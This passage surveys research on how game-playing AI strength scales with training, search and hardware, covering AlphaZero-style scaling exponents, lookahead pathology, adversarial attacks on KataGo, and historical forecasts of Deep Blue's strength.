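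The two exponents together show how large a network should be for a given budget. If strength grows as N^0.88, where N is the number of parameters, and as C^0.55 along the frontier, where C is compute, then the best size grows as C^(0.55/0.88), or roughly C^0.62. With ten times the compute, a program should use a network about 4.2 times as large and give it about 2.4 times as much practice. The derivation is not rigorous, because the first exponent comes from fully trained networks and networks on the frontier are not. But the sizes of the best networks closely followed the predicted trend.

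An agent can easily confuse this frontier with its own learning curve. A network of fixed size reaches the frontier at one point in its training, improves for a while longer and then levels off. If the agent extrapolates from this curve, it will conclude that more training would add almost no strength, even when a larger network would keep improving. AlphaZero's learning curves have long, nearly flat ends. According to Neumann and Gros, its networks could have been up to a hundred times too small for the compute used on them if the law for the two small games also applied to chess, shogi and Go, which they were unsure about.

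The frontier in Hex is much steeper. From Jones's data, Neumann and Gros estimate an exponent of about 1.3, slightly above the 1.25 given by the rounded slope. They found an exponent of only 0.37 in Oware, a board game in which their largest networks played worse than smaller ones. The table shows what each exponent would mean for someone buying computing power, as long as play stays below the ceiling.

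| Source of the exponent | Exponent | Elo gained from ten times the training | Expected score against its former self | Compute needed to gain 400 Elo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oware | 0.37 | 148 | 70% | about 500 times |
| Connect Four and Pentago | 0.55 | 220 | 78% | 66 times |
| Toy model | 1 | 400 | 91% | 10 times |
| Hex | 1.3 | 520 | 95% | 6 times |

A forecast can correctly assume a straight line but get the slope wrong by using the exponent from another game. If developers use the exponent from Hex to plan a 400-point gain in Connect Four, they will increase compute sixfold and gain only about 170 points. If they use the exponent from Connect Four to plan the same gain in Hex, they will multiply compute by 66 when six times would have been enough.

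Neumann and Gros don't know why the exponents differ. They suggest that the cause may be the games or the networks, since Jones increased both depth and width while they increased only width. They also left most of the training settings untuned and warn that tuning could change their exponents. Draws may also contribute, since they shrink rating gaps and Hex has none. Connect Four and Pentago are quite different games but have nearly identical exponents, which could mean that the exponent depends more on the training setup than on the game. If so, even results from the same game could mislead an agent that trains differently.

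A theory that explained the exponent would make borrowing its value unnecessary. Neumann and Gros (2024), in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, looked for an explanation in how often different positions occur. Every game begins from the same position and then branches, so a few positions are very common and most are rare. They found that a position's frequency fell as a power of its frequency rank, a pattern known as Zipf's law in the study of word frequencies. The networks evaluated the most common positions best, even though these tend to come early in the game and take a solver longest to work out.

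They also changed how randomly the trained Connect Four players chose their moves, and the frequency pattern and the exponent for network size changed together. A program might therefore be able to estimate its exponent from the positions it encounters, before starting a large training run. But the two quantities were not proportional, although a related theory of language models predicts that they should be, and the test covered only one game. The result does not yet give an agent a way to calculate the exponent for a new game.

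### How much search can training replace?

In Jones's experiments, a program given ten times as much training could play equally well with about one-fifteenth of the search. For example, a Hex program that needed to search 1,500 nodes per move could search 100 instead after ten times the training. This reduction stops at one node, the smallest possible search.

Whether extra training or extra search is the better use of computing power depends on how much the program will play. Suppose it has used an amount T on training so far and expects to use S on search over all its future games. Training ten times as much takes an extra 9T and saves 14/15 of S, so it reduces the total if S is more than about 9.6 times T. More search is probably better for a program entering one tournament, and more training for one that will play millions of games.

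This calculation assumes a constant exchange rate, but Epoch AI found that the rate changes with strength. Among weak Hex players, ten times the training replaced about 40 times as much search. Close to perfect play, replacing 13 times the search took about 40 times the training, or about 5 times the search for each tenfold increase in training. At perfect play, more training could no longer replace search. Larger networks alone got no closer than about 500 points to perfect play, and further progress needed more search. A program that measured the exchange rate while it was weak could therefore overestimate the value of later training by a factor of about eight.

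A larger network also needs more compute for each search pass. Neumann and Gros had fully trained Connect Four networks play each other with equal run-time compute, so the larger ones searched fewer positions. Larger networks played better only up to a certain size, and that size increased when both players had more run-time compute. An agent that uses new computing power for a larger network may therefore need still more to run it.

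### Training without an opponent

Many tasks have a score but no opponent, and the score may not rise smoothly with training. *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning* (Hilton, Tang and Schulman, 2023) gives the example of StarPilot, a shooting game that awards one point for each enemy destroyed and ten for finishing a level. A player needs some skill at aiming and dodging to average 5 or 10 points, but not much more to average 15 or 20. A forecast based on early scores would therefore underestimate later ones.

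Hilton and colleagues avoided the problem by measuring performance in units of compute. They define a player's intrinsic performance as the least training compute that any network in the same family needs to reach the same average score. If the most efficient network needs 50 units to average 15 points, every player that averages 15 points has an intrinsic performance of 50. After excluding the start of training, they found that intrinsic performance followed power laws in network size and in the amount of practice. This held for three simple video games, a one-on-one version of the strategy game Dota 2 and a digit-recognition task.

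An agent can use these laws to decide how to divide a budget between a larger network and more practice, but not to predict what score a larger budget will reach, because the performance scale is defined by the compute needed to reach known scores. Hilton and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot extrapolate to unseen levels of performance without some other measure that rises smoothly.

They found such a measure in CoinRun, a game in which the player either collects a coin or fails. In the easy version, the ratio of failures to successes fell in proportion to compute raised to the power −0.40, so each tenfold increase in compute cut the ratio by about 60%. Three tenfold increases would raise a 90% success rate to 95.8%, then 98.3%, then 99.3%. The gains shrink from 5.8 percentage points to 1.0, although the ratio falls by the same factor each time.

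The choice between such measures also affects whether an agent with more compute appears to keep its lead. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, consider two developers whose computing power grows exponentially, one faster than the other. They prove that the gap between the two eventually closes on any measure with an upper limit, such as a success rate. The gap does not close on a rating that keeps rising with the logarithm of compute.

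The amount of training needed also varied greatly between tasks. For networks of the same size, Dota 2 needed about 2,000 times as much training as digit recognition to use compute efficiently. An agent that based its forecast on the wrong task could therefore be badly wrong about the starting point as well as the slope.

Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, criticise earlier work, including that by Jones, by Neumann and Gros, and by Hilton and colleagues, for not testing its forecasts on larger training runs. This is a little harsh on Jones, who did predict results on larger boards. Zheng and colleagues trained players for StarPilot and for Craftax, a game of survival and exploration. The players never played each other, but Zheng and colleagues gave them Elo ratings by having each pair attempt the same set of levels and counting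 the higher scorer on each level as the winner.

Researchers fitted a straight line to the ratings over a hundredfold range of training compute, then extended it to runs 10 and 100 times larger than the largest one used in the fit.

| Game | Compute beyond the fitted range | Predicted rating | Measured rating | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarPilot | 10 times | 1,152 | 1,111 | +41 |
| Craftax | 10 times | 2,043 | 2,088 | −45 |
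| StarPilot | 100 times | 1,392 | 1,312 | +80 |
| Craftax | 100 times | 2,267 | 2,186 | +81 |

The same method worked much less well with average scores. In Craftax, a straight line did not fit even the smaller runs used to draw it. But ratings only compare players within a group, so an overseer cannot tell from a player's rating what it will be able to do in Craftax.

Assuming a constant gain per doubling predicted the gain from extra training better than the gain from extra search, although the comparison is between very different games. At 100 times the training compute, the predicted gain, measured from the end of the fitted line, was 20% too high in StarPilot and 22% too high in Craftax. For a 128-fold increase in search, Houdini's predicted gain was 63% too high.

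Gains from single steps were less predictable than total gains. Zheng and colleagues used their fitted law to choose the network size for both of the larger runs. Between those runs, the StarPilot player gained 210 points, close to the predicted 241, but the Craftax player gained 123, well below the predicted 224. An agent that had finished the smaller Craftax run slightly ahead of its forecast would have expected nearly twice the improvement it got from the next tenfold increase in computing power.

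## When do the curves jump, stall or turn downward?

The Craftax player still improved with its last tenfold increase in training, though by less than expected. In some games, a program gets worse when its developers enlarge its network or let it search longer, even if they change nothing else about the method.

### Larger networks that play worse

Neumann and Gros trained AlphaZero-style networks of increasing size on checkers and on Oware, in which players sow seeds around a board and capture some of them. In both games, strength at first rose with network size along a power law, as it had in Connect Four and Pentago, but abruptly began to fall beyond a certain size. A second set of Oware networks, trained with different settings, achieved higher ratings, so the first set had not reached the ceiling of perfect play.

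Oware and checkers have an unusual structure because players remove pieces, so the tree of possible games first widens and then narrows. In Connect Four and Pentago, players keep adding pieces, and the number of possible positions stays large until the end. Two kings can stand on a checkers board in only 992 arrangements, for example, so the same few endings come up often in the training games. In Oware, the hundred most common positions are all openings, but from about the 164th most common onwards, more than 80% are endings.

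Neumann and Gros suggest that large networks learn these endings at the expense of the openings. Networks learn the most common positions first, so a small network has room for little besides the openings, while a large one also learns many endings. As the program improves, the correct predictions for openings change, because an opening that leads to a draw between weak players may lead to a win between strong ones. The correct predictions for endings hardly change, because the game is nearly decided by then. Earlier research found that a network can lose some of its capacity when the answers it has to learn keep changing.

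After such a change, a small network is wrong about most of what it has learned and has to relearn the openings. A large network is still right about the many endings it has learned, so its average error stays low, and training may leave its predictions for the openings poor. For a program that also searches, accuracy in endings matters less than accuracy in openings, because search can solve a simple ending with almost no guidance but depends on the network in the opening.

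The measured errors fit this account. Larger Oware networks predicted the results of endings better than smaller ones, but the results of openings worse. As the largest network trained, its errors on endings fell throughout, while those on openings fell at first and later rose.

These measurements are good evidence of forgetting but weaker evidence about its cause, and Neumann and Gros call their mechanism hypothetical. Removing all late positions from the training data does not solve the problem in Oware, so the harmful knowledge probably overlaps only partly with knowledge of endings. Their analysis also leaves out positions that occurred only once, which are most of the positions the networks encountered. In checkers, endings become common more gradually, which makes their influence harder to see. The link between narrowing trees and falling strength is based on four games.

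A forecaster looking only at the ratings would have had no warning, because the early points followed the same kind of line as in Connect Four, where the trend held almost to perfect play. The rules of the game might have helped, since a forecaster can use them to work out before training whether the game's tree narrows towards the end. According to Neumann and Gros, chess and Go don't have this structure. Pieces leave the board in chess too, but checkmate can come while many remain.

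The errors on openings grew smoothly with network size across all the networks compared, so they may have been growing while the ratings were still rising. They might also have served as a warning of the fall, but Neumann and Gros did not test whether they could predict it.

A developer who discovers the problem can go back to a smaller network and lose only the cost of the failed training run, so the compute frontier flattens rather than falls. But an agent that bought computing power to train a much larger network, and never compared it with the old one, could end up weaker than before.

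### Searching deeper and choosing worse

Most game programs before AlphaZero used minimax search, which assumes that each player will choose their best move. The program evaluates the positions at the end of its search and works backwards to the current move. According to *Lookahead Pathology in Real Time Path Finding* (2006), early attempts to explain why this works led Dana Nau and Donald Beal to the surprising discovery, around 1980, that minimax made the evaluation errors larger in their mathematical models.

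*An Investigation of the Causes of Pathology in Games* (Nau, 1982) reports the same effect in a playable game that Judea Pearl had invented for another purpose. The board is a grid filled at random with ones and zeros. One player cuts it in half vertically and discards one half, then the other does the same horizontally, and they take turns until one square remains. If that square contains a one, the player who moved last wins. A program can evaluate a position by counting the ones.

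Nau also devised a variant with the same moves, in which the strength of a position changes gradually. Each move raises or lowers a running total by one point at random, and the last square contains a one if the final total is positive. Nearby positions in the tree therefore have similar totals. The table gives the chance of choosing correctly between a winning move and a losing one with ten moves left. A random guess would be right 50% of the time.

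| Search depth in plies | Pearl's game | Gradual variant |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67.5% | 88.2% |
| 2 | 66.6% | 90.1% |
| 4 | 65.8% | 93.3% |
| 6 | 65.0% | 96.2% |
| 8 | 58.1% | 98.4% |
| 9 | 100% | 100% |

In Pearl's game, a program that searches eight plies deep makes worse decisions than one that searches a single ply. At nine plies its play becomes perfect, because the search reaches close enough to the end of the game to determine the result. An agent that had measured its play at depths one to eight would conclude that further search was harmful, when one more ply would make its play perfect. Computation alone causes this capability jump, as it does the sudden start of improvement in Hex, and anyone who knows how many moves remain can easily predict it.

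Search corrects more errors when neighbouring positions have the same outcome. Suppose a program misjudges each position 10% of the time, independently. If a player has two moves and both lose, the search picks the one that looks better, so it mistakes the position for a win if it misjudges either move. This happens 19% of the time. Now suppose the opponent, one ply earlier, can choose between two positions of this kind. The search gets the opponent's position wrong only if it misjudges both, which happens 0.19² = 3.6% of the time. Two plies of search therefore reduce the error from 10% to 3.6% when neighbouring positions agree. Such agreement is less common when wins and losses are scattered at random.

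Researchers later identified other conditions under which deeper search makes decisions worse. Nau, Luštrek and colleagues (2010), in *When is it better not to look ahead?*, tested several factors in artificial and real games. Deeper search did the most harm when each position had many possible moves, nearby positions had little in common, and the evaluation could take only a few values. Abramson (2013), in *A Cure for Pathological Behavior in Games that Use Minimax*, studied games in which every win comes at the same depth. Deeper search made decisions worse if the program recognised wins only at the bottom of the tree, but not if it could recognise them at various levels.

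Chess avoids most of these conditions. A strong position usually leads to other strong positions, evaluations take many different values, and checkmate can come at almost any point. Nau rejected an earlier suggestion that deeper search does no harm in chess because evaluations become more accurate towards the end of the game. In Pearl's game, counting ones becomes much more accurate near the end, yet deeper search still does harm. Chess programs of the time were also notoriously inaccurate in endgames.

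Nau and colleagues found some situations in two chess endgames, a modified version of the board game kalah and a sliding-tile puzzle where looking further ahead led to worse decisions. The rating curves for Fritz and Houdini average over whole games, so they could keep rising even if extra search made some decisions worse.

### When averages hide a losing move

Unlike minimax, Monte Carlo tree search values a move by averaging the results of the positions it has visited after that move. In *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, Nguyen and Ramanujan (2022) asked whether this method could also get worse with more computation. They created artificial games with an adjustable critical rate, the chance that an alternative to the winning move gives up the win. At a critical rate of 100%, every winning position has exactly one winning move.

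The experiments used 500 games for each combination of settings and between 10 and 100,000 passes of search. At a critical rate of 100%, more search led to worse decisions regardless of the other settings. In some games the program chose well after 100 passes and worse after 10,000. At a critical rate of 90%, the harm appeared mainly when each position had many moves and the search spread its passes evenly, and at 50% the harm almost disappeared.

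The cause is clearest when each position has two moves and the critical rate is 100%. One ply after the good move, every position is a win for the player, compared with half of the positions one ply after the bad move. Over the next three plies, the shares are 50% and 25%, then 75% and 62.5%, then 37.5% and 31.25%, so the gap halves with each ply. As a search that spreads its passes evenly adds more deep positions to its averages, the averages for the two moves become nearly equal. This happens even if the search evaluates every position perfectly.

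Nguyen and Ramanujan estimated that 40–50% of their sampled chess positions had critical rates above 90%, so chess contains many risky positions. They did not show that Monte Carlo search gets worse at chess with more search, and Braun's chess program was still improving at 100,000 passes per move. Nguyen and Ramanujan advise developers to plot performance against search effort before relying on Monte Carlo search in a new setting.

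A more common problem in chess is that extra passes go to the wrong places. In *On Adversarial Search Spaces and Sampling-Based Planning*, Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman (2010) studied traps, which are moves that let the opponent force a win within a few plies. In about 12% of 200 grandmaster games, the player to move after 47 plies could fall into a trap at most five plies deep.

A minimax search finds such a trap as soon as it searches one ply beyond it, because it examines every reply. Monte Carlo search found traps three plies deep but usually missed deeper ones. In one position with a five-ply trap, it valued the losing move at −0.066 and its preferred move at −0.056, on a scale where −1 is a certain loss. Ramanujan and colleagues then started the search inside the trap and ran ten times as many passes as the number of nodes minimax needed, but the value stayed above −0.15. About 70%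 of the passes went deeper than the five plies that mattered.

The version tested had no neural network. AlphaZero's strength in chess suggests that a trained network can direct the search towards many of the replies that earlier versions missed. But forecasting remains difficult even with a network. Mathematicians have proved that the standard form of Monte Carlo search eventually finds the best move, but in the worst case the time needed grows faster than exponentially with the depth of the tree. A program's estimate can stay almost unchanged through a tenfold increase in search, then collapse when the program finds the opponent's winning reply.

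### Weaknesses that search reduces but does not remove

Go programs far stronger than any human still lose to an opponent that human amateurs can beat. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program solely to defeat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. The attacker lures KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then captures it. Training the attacker took less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo.

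The attacker won all 1,048 test games against KataGo playing without search. It won 95.7% of games when KataGo used 4,096 search passes per move, and 72% when KataGo used ten million. *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* reports that KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% until a move or two before it loses the ring.

Search had a different effect on later attacks, which targeted versions of KataGo that had trained against the first attack. *Adversarial policies in Go* and *Iterated adversarial training*, two web pages that accompany the follow-up research, give results for two of these later attacks. The table converts the changes in win rate into KataGo's rating gain against each attacker.

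| Attack | Attacker's wins with less search | Attacker's wins with more search | KataGo's gain per doubling of search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stalling attack on a specially hardened network | 91.5% at 512 passes | 5% at 4,096 | about 310 Elo |
| Ring attack on the December 2023 network | 65% at 4,096 passes | 27% at 65,536 | about 70 Elo |
| Original ring attack on the 2022 network | 95.7% at 4,096 passes | 72% at ten million | about 33 Elo |

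Eight times as much search almost eliminates the first weakness, but against the original attack, KataGo gained only about 375 points from more than eleven doublings of search. If that rate continued, it would need about 300 million passes per move to win half its games. A forecast based on ordinary opponents would not have shown this, because the benefit of extra search depends on which weakness the opponent exploits.

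More training has not solved the problem either. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tests three defences. In one, KataGo's developer had already added examples of the ring attack to its training games. The resulting networks defended well against the original attacker, but after further training, a new attacker won 56% of its games against the May 2024 network, even when the network used 65,536 passes per move.

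For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues alternately trained a defender and an attacker for nine rounds. The final defender beat all the attackers from earlier rounds, but the last attacker, trained with about a quarter as much computation as the defender, still won 42% of games at 65,536 passes. The third defence replaced KataGo's type of network with a vision transformer, a design from image recognition, and it also lost to a ring attack. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes the weakness, since a program that only plays copies of itself may never explore these positions. The May 2024 network was the newest they tested.

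### Jumps from new methods

The steepest rise in computer Go came from a change of method. By 2015, the leading programs combined Monte Carlo search with fast, rough simulations of the rest of the game, and played at the level of strong amateurs. DeepMind's AlphaGo added one neural network to suggest moves and another to evaluate positions. In DeepMind's tests, a single-machine version of AlphaGo had a rating of about 2,890, compared with about 1,930 for Crazy Stone, the best of the earlier programs tested. Running AlphaGo on more than twenty times as many processors raised its rating to about 3,140.

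By this comparison, the new method added about 960 points and the extra hardware about 250. The comparison does not fully separate the two, because even the single-machine version of AlphaGo used eight graphics processors and Crazy Stone used none. But nobody could have predicted AlphaGo's rating by extending Crazy Stone's curve to longer thinking times. The method changed again with AlphaGo Zero, which learned entirely from self-play. It won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol, while using four specialised processors during play instead of 48.

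In chess, where conventional programs were already very strong, new methods gained less. AlphaZero won 28 games and drew 72 in its first published match with Stockfish 8, which corresponds to a lead of about 100 points. It examined about 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million. In August 2020 the Stockfish project added a small neural network that ordinary processors could run quickly, and measured a gain of about 90 points in its own tests. At 70 points per doubling of speed, that is equivalent to using a computer 2.4 times as fast.

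In poker, thinking time during play was of little use until a new method made it valuable. The strongest programs used to calculate most of their strategy beforehand and look up their moves during play. They couldn't simply search ahead from the actual hand, as a chess program does from the current position, because the cards are hidden and the value of a bet depends on how the player would have bet with other cards. Opponents will fold if a player bets only with strong hands, and they will call if the player bluffs too often.

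Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm developed search methods that take all the possible hands into account. Their program Libratus beat four leading professionals over 120,000 hands in 2017. Modicum, a smaller program from 2018, searches only part of the way through a hand and then assumes that the opponent can choose among several ways of playing the rest, so it doesn't rely on a single guess about the opponent. Modicum used 700 processor-hours to prepare its strategy and narrowly beat Baby Tartanian8, an earlier champion that had used about two million.

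Brown later estimated that letting a poker program think for 20 seconds improved its play as much as making it 100,000 times larger and training it 100,000 times longer would have. The comparison is rough, but it shows how badly an agent could misjudge the value of run-time compute if it relied on tests of older programs. Those tests would have correctly shown little benefit from thinking longer, but the result would apply only to programs that had no good way to use the time.

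### Hardware overhang

A new method can raise performance suddenly if the computers it needs already exist. This can happen when there is a hardware overhang, meaning that available computers could support much better performance than current methods achieve.

IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 with 30 processors and 480 special-purpose chess chips. Tests that limited Stockfish 8, released in 2016, to searching fewer and fewer positions suggest that it could have matched Kasparov's rating of about 2,850 on a 100 MHz Intel 486, a home-computer processor from 1994, and would have rated about 3,000 on a typical good home computer from 1997. Deep Blue could examine as many as 200 million positions a second, while Stockfish 8 examines only about 6,200 on a 75 MHz Pentium from 1995.

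The tests suggest that the overhang in chess is about ten years of hardware progress, or a factor of 100 to 1,000 in computing power. The estimate has errors in both directions. Stockfish had a gigabyte of memory, far more than a home computer of the time had, so the tests overstate how well it would have played on the old machine. They also mostly matched Stockfish against slower copies of itself, which probably exaggerates how much strength it loses on slower hardware and makes the old machine look worse.

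The size of the overhang also depends on the new method. Leela Chess Zero, a neural program modelled on AlphaZero, reaches about 3,000 on a 200 MHz Pentium, but Stockfish 8 reaches the same level with about half the computing power. Neural programs run much better on graphics processors, which home computers of the 1990s lacked. Some ideas behind modern programs would therefore have been less useful in 1997, even if someone had thought of them.

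### Separating the machine from the method

The chess ratings that AI Impacts studied reflect both better programs and faster hardware. They contain no jump equal to ten or more years of progress at the previous rate, but AI Impacts noted one of about four years in 2008. The top rating on the Swedish list used in the study rose by about 300 points between the end of 2007 and the end of 2008. The new leader, Deep Rybka 3, was a better program than its predecessor, but it also ran on a four-core machine instead of a much slower single-core one. The size of the jump alone can't show how much each change contributed.

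To apply the same measure to AlphaGo, we have to estimate how fast earlier Go programs were improving. AlphaGo's 960-point lead over Crazy Stone would have arrived almost five years early if those programs had been gaining 200 points a year, and about 19 years early if they had been gaining 50. Go looks more discontinuous than chess in either case, but only the slower trend would put it above the ten-year threshold.

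Running the old and new programs on both the old and new machines separates the two causes directly. The difference between the programs on the same machine is the gain from the method, and the difference between the machines with the same program is the gain from computing power. These gains may not add up to the total improvement, because a better program may gain more from a faster machine than the old program did, as poker programs did once they could search.

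The same distinction applies to training. KataGo overtook two earlier AlphaZero-style programs, ELF OpenGo and Leela Zero, after the equivalent of 513 days of training on a single graphics processor. ELF OpenGo had won all 20 of its games against top professionals. KataGo's developer estimated that the improved training method needed about one-fiftieth as much computation as comparable programs, and Wang and colleagues put the reduction at several orders of magnitude. An agent that had measured ELF OpenGo's learning curve could have estimated the gain from fifty times as much training, but it couldn't have predicted from the curve that a better method would make most of that training unnecessary.

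## How well did people predict machines that had not yet been built?

The forecast for Houdini was made with hindsight, but chess programmers also predicted the strength of machines that had not yet been built. Some of their predictions survive in dated articles and newsgroup messages, and Deep Blue's matches against Garry Kasparov later tested the boldest ones.

### How deep would a champion have to search?

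In a February 2005 interview, Ken Thompson recalled some rough calculations from the early 1980s, when the chess machine Belle was gaining about 100 rating points from each doubling of computing power. He had estimated that a machine searching 12 or 13 plies would be world class and would compete for the title, but might not win it.

Thompson remembered that Belle played at about 2,300 when it searched 8 plies. The best human players were then roughly 500 points stronger, so the estimate implied a gain of 100 to 125 points per ply, about half of what Belle had gained in its matches against itself. Monroe Newborn, a computer scientist who organised the early computer chess championships, had suggested a simpler rule, that every doubling of speed adds 100 points. If each ply takes 5.5 times as much work as the last, the rule gives about 250 points per ply, and a machine would catch the champion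 sooner, at 10 plies. Joe Condon and Thompson reported in 1983 that Newborn's rule held for Belle between 4 and 6 plies but overestimated the gains beyond that.

Deep Blue searched about 12 plies in 1997, when it narrowly beat Kasparov after losing to him the year before. That is very close to what Thompson described, but he was speaking eight years after the win, and messages from the early 1980s are more pessimistic. In *Re: Limitations of brute-force programs*, Gillogly (1981) mentions 11 plies as Thompson's figure, apparently for the deepest search brute force could manage. Gillogly's own limit for a program called TECH was 13 plies, which would have taken about 400,000 parallel processors. Deep Blue used 480 special-purpose chips to search 12 plies, but it also followed forcing lines to about 40 plies, so its depth is not strictly comparable with Belle's.

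Thompson's forecast of the date was much less accurate. *John McCarthy and computer chess* (mclure, 1981), a newsgroup post from 25 November 1981, reported that Thompson expected a computer world champion in 25 to 30 years, and that brute force might have reached its limit. Deep Blue beat the world champion fifteen and a half years later. If Thompson held both views at the time, they imply a forecast about hardware. Each extra ply multiplies the computation by 5.5, so going from 8 plies to 12 or 13 takes between 900 and 5,000 times as much. That increase would take 25 to 30 years if computing power doubled only every two or three years. The search speed of the machines that led to Deep Blue doubled about every 13 months between 1988 and 1997.

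### A machine a thousand times faster

The people who built those machines expected to succeed even sooner. *A Grandmaster Chess Machine* (Hsu, Anantharaman and colleagues, October 1990) described Deep Thought, which examined 750,000 positions a second, and its planned successor. The new machine would examine more than a billion, enough to search 14 or 15 plies deep in most lines and 30 to 60 in forcing ones. "If the observed relation between processing speed and playing strength holds", they wrote, it would play at a rating of 3,400, about 800 points above Deep Thought and 500 above Kasparov's record. They thought it might defeat the world champion as soon as 1992.

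The article's other figures show where the 800 points came from. A billion positions a second is about 1,300 times Deep Thought's speed. Each further ply multiplies the number of positions by about six, so the extra speed allows a search four plies deeper (6⁴ = 1,296). At the old rule of 200 points per ply, four plies add 800 points, or 77 for each of more than ten successive doublings of speed.

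The Deep Thought team's judgement of their planned machine was better than the rating of 3,400 they extrapolated for it in Scientific American. Alliot (1990), in *Feng's (Deep Thought) article in Scientific American (long)*, translated for an English-speaking newsgroup an objection by the French commentator Pierre Nolot, who thought the team did not seem to believe their own figure. A player rated 3,400 would score about 24 points in 25 games against Kasparov, whom Nolot rated at 2,800, so the team should have predicted an easy win. Instead they wrote that speed alone would allow the machine to "mount a serious challenge", and that it would need other improvements to win. Feng-hsiung Hsu replied two days later that the figure was "simple minded extrapolation" and that the English text made the team's reservations fairly obvious.

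In 1990, Hans Berliner, Gordon Goetsch, Murray Campbell and Carl Ebeling argued that projected gains had repeatedly been too high, and that a program could not reach championship level by searching deeper unless it also had more knowledge of chess. Berliner's program Hitech was Deep Thought's main rival, and Campbell was also one of the four people who wrote the article predicting 3,400.

A third forecast assumes smaller gains from added speed. Robinson (1995), in *Speculation*, projects five years ahead from the best machine of 1990. The projection assumes that chips would become 30 times faster and that running about a thousand of them in parallel would multiply the speed by another 250, for a total of 3.75 billion positions a second. It extends Thompson's measurements to conclude that, above a rating of 2,500, each doubling of speed adds only about 40 points. It therefore predicts a rating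 near 3,000 for a machine almost four times as fast as the one that was forecast to reach 3,400.

### What Deep Blue's matches showed

Hsu (1999) reports that the chips in IBM's finished machine, Deep Blue, could in theory examine about a billion positions a second, as planned, but that the machine sustained only 200 million because it could not keep all the chips doing useful work. Its ordinary search reached about 12 plies instead of 14 or 15, but its search of forcing lines reached about 40, within the range the team had predicted.

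In February 1996 Deep Blue was level with Kasparov after four games, then lost the last two games and the match, 4–2. An improved version won the rematch in May 1997, 3.5–2.5. Hsu estimated Deep Blue's performance rating in the rematch at about 2,875, based on the score and Kasparov's international rating of about 2,815, but warned that six games were too few to take the number seriously.

The 1997 result can't be compared directly with the predicted rating of 3,400, because the 1990 article used American ratings, which ran higher. It is fairer to compare leads over Kasparov. The article predicted a lead of 500 points, and the 1997 score corresponds to about 60. Six games are too few to measure a rating, but they are enough to rule out a 500-point lead, because a player with that lead would have less than a 1% chance of scoring 3.5 or lower.

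The error came partly from the machine's speed and partly from the curve relating speed to rating. Deep Blue was about 267 times as fast as Deep Thought, a gain of eight doublings when more than ten had been predicted. The table shows the result of applying each rule to Deep Blue's actual speed, starting from Deep Thought's rating of 300 points below Kasparov's.

| Rule | Elo per doubling | Gain from eight doublings | Lead over Kasparov |
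|---|---|---|---|
| Newborn | 100 | about 800 | about 500 |
| Hsu and colleagues | 77 | about 620 | about 320 |
| Robinson | 40 | about 320 | about 20 |
| Result of the 1997 match | 45 | about 360 | about 60 |

The 3,400 forecast missed by 440 points, of which the missing speed explains about 180 and the curve the other 260. The evidence is weaker against the curve than against the forecast itself, because a player with a true lead of 320 points would have at most about a 5% chance of doing as badly as Deep Blue did.

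Robinson's rule is very close. But the 45 points in the last row also include the effect of the team's other improvements between 1988 and 1997, so if those helped at all, doubling the speed added fewer than 45 points. Robinson's predicted final rating of 3,000 also depended on hardware that nobody built in time. Deep Blue in 1997 had about one-nineteenth of the speed that Robinson thought possible by 1995.

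The steeper rules described the past fairly well. A chart in Moravec's *ROBOT* (1998) shows computer chess ratings rising from 800 to over 2,700 between 1956 and 1997, while the number of move sequences that machines could explore grew ten-millionfold. Ratings therefore rose by an average of about 82 points per doubling over 23 doublings. This average combines the large gains of weak early programs with the smaller gains of strong later ones, and it attributes to hardware some gains that came from better programs. A forecaster who used it for the last eight doublings would have made nearly the same mistake as Hsu's team.

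Other forecasters later predicted the gain per doubling itself. In Blass and Laskos's forum thread *Diminishing returns of increasing search depth*, Kai Laskos estimated that doubling a program's thinking time gained it about 70 points and predicted that this would fall to 50 by 2017. Laskos had bet a bottle of champagne on 45, due on 1 August 2017. The gains measured for Stockfish 9, released a few months after that date, shrank with longer thinking times, so the direction of the forecast was right. But they ranged from 109 points down to 45, so the outcome of the bet depends on which thinking time is used.

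### How much of the gain came from speed?

Berliner and colleagues had argued that a machine would need more knowledge as well as deeper search, and Hsu drew much the same conclusion from the 1996 match. Kasparov had found gaps in Deep Blue's knowledge during the first four games and exploited them in the last two. He had predicted in 1990 that the best players would be able to do this even against a machine that examined a billion positions a second.

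In 1984 the program Cray Blitz played four games against David Levy, an International Master of about the same strength, and lost all four because Levy knew the typical weaknesses of computers. Ratings from tournaments, where each opponent meets the machine only once or twice, therefore overstate how well it will do in a match against someone who has studied it. Hsu's slides, *Designing a Single Chip Chess Grandmaster While Knowing Nothing About Chess*, describe Deep Thought as a grandmaster in tournaments but not in matches. The 1990 forecast was open to this error because it extended a curve of ratings to predict a match against the best-prepared opponent in the world.

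For the rematch, the team redesigned the chip to hold as much chess knowledge as possible and treated speed as secondary. The new evaluation covered features including king safety, pawn structure and trapped pieces, and programmers adjusted the feature weights between games during the match. More software work could have made the machine two to four times as fast, but the team spent the time on chess knowledge instead. By their own 1990 rule, the extra speed would have added 77 to 154 rating points, so they evidently expected to gain more from the knowledge.

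Early in 1997, a hardware bug allowed a rough comparison of Deep Blue and commercial programs at equal speed. The bug slowed a single Deep Blue chip to between 7% and 14% of its normal speed, about as fast as the best commercial program on an ordinary PC. The slowed chip won all ten games it played against two of the top commercial programs. Hsu calculated with about 95% confidence that it was at least 200 points stronger than they were, and 200 points is the gain expected under the 1990 rule from a sixfold increase in speed.

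This does not mean that knowledge was worth 200 points against Kasparov, because the chip won repeatedly by exploiting the same weaknesses in its opponents. Hsu cautioned that the result had no bearing on the chip's real playing strength. The chip also searched differently from the commercial programs, so its evaluation may not account for the whole result. But the test shows how much two programs can differ at the same speed. In 1990 the team admitted that Deep Thought's evaluation was worse than that of the top commercial machines. By 1997 their evaluation was probably more complicated than any published by then.

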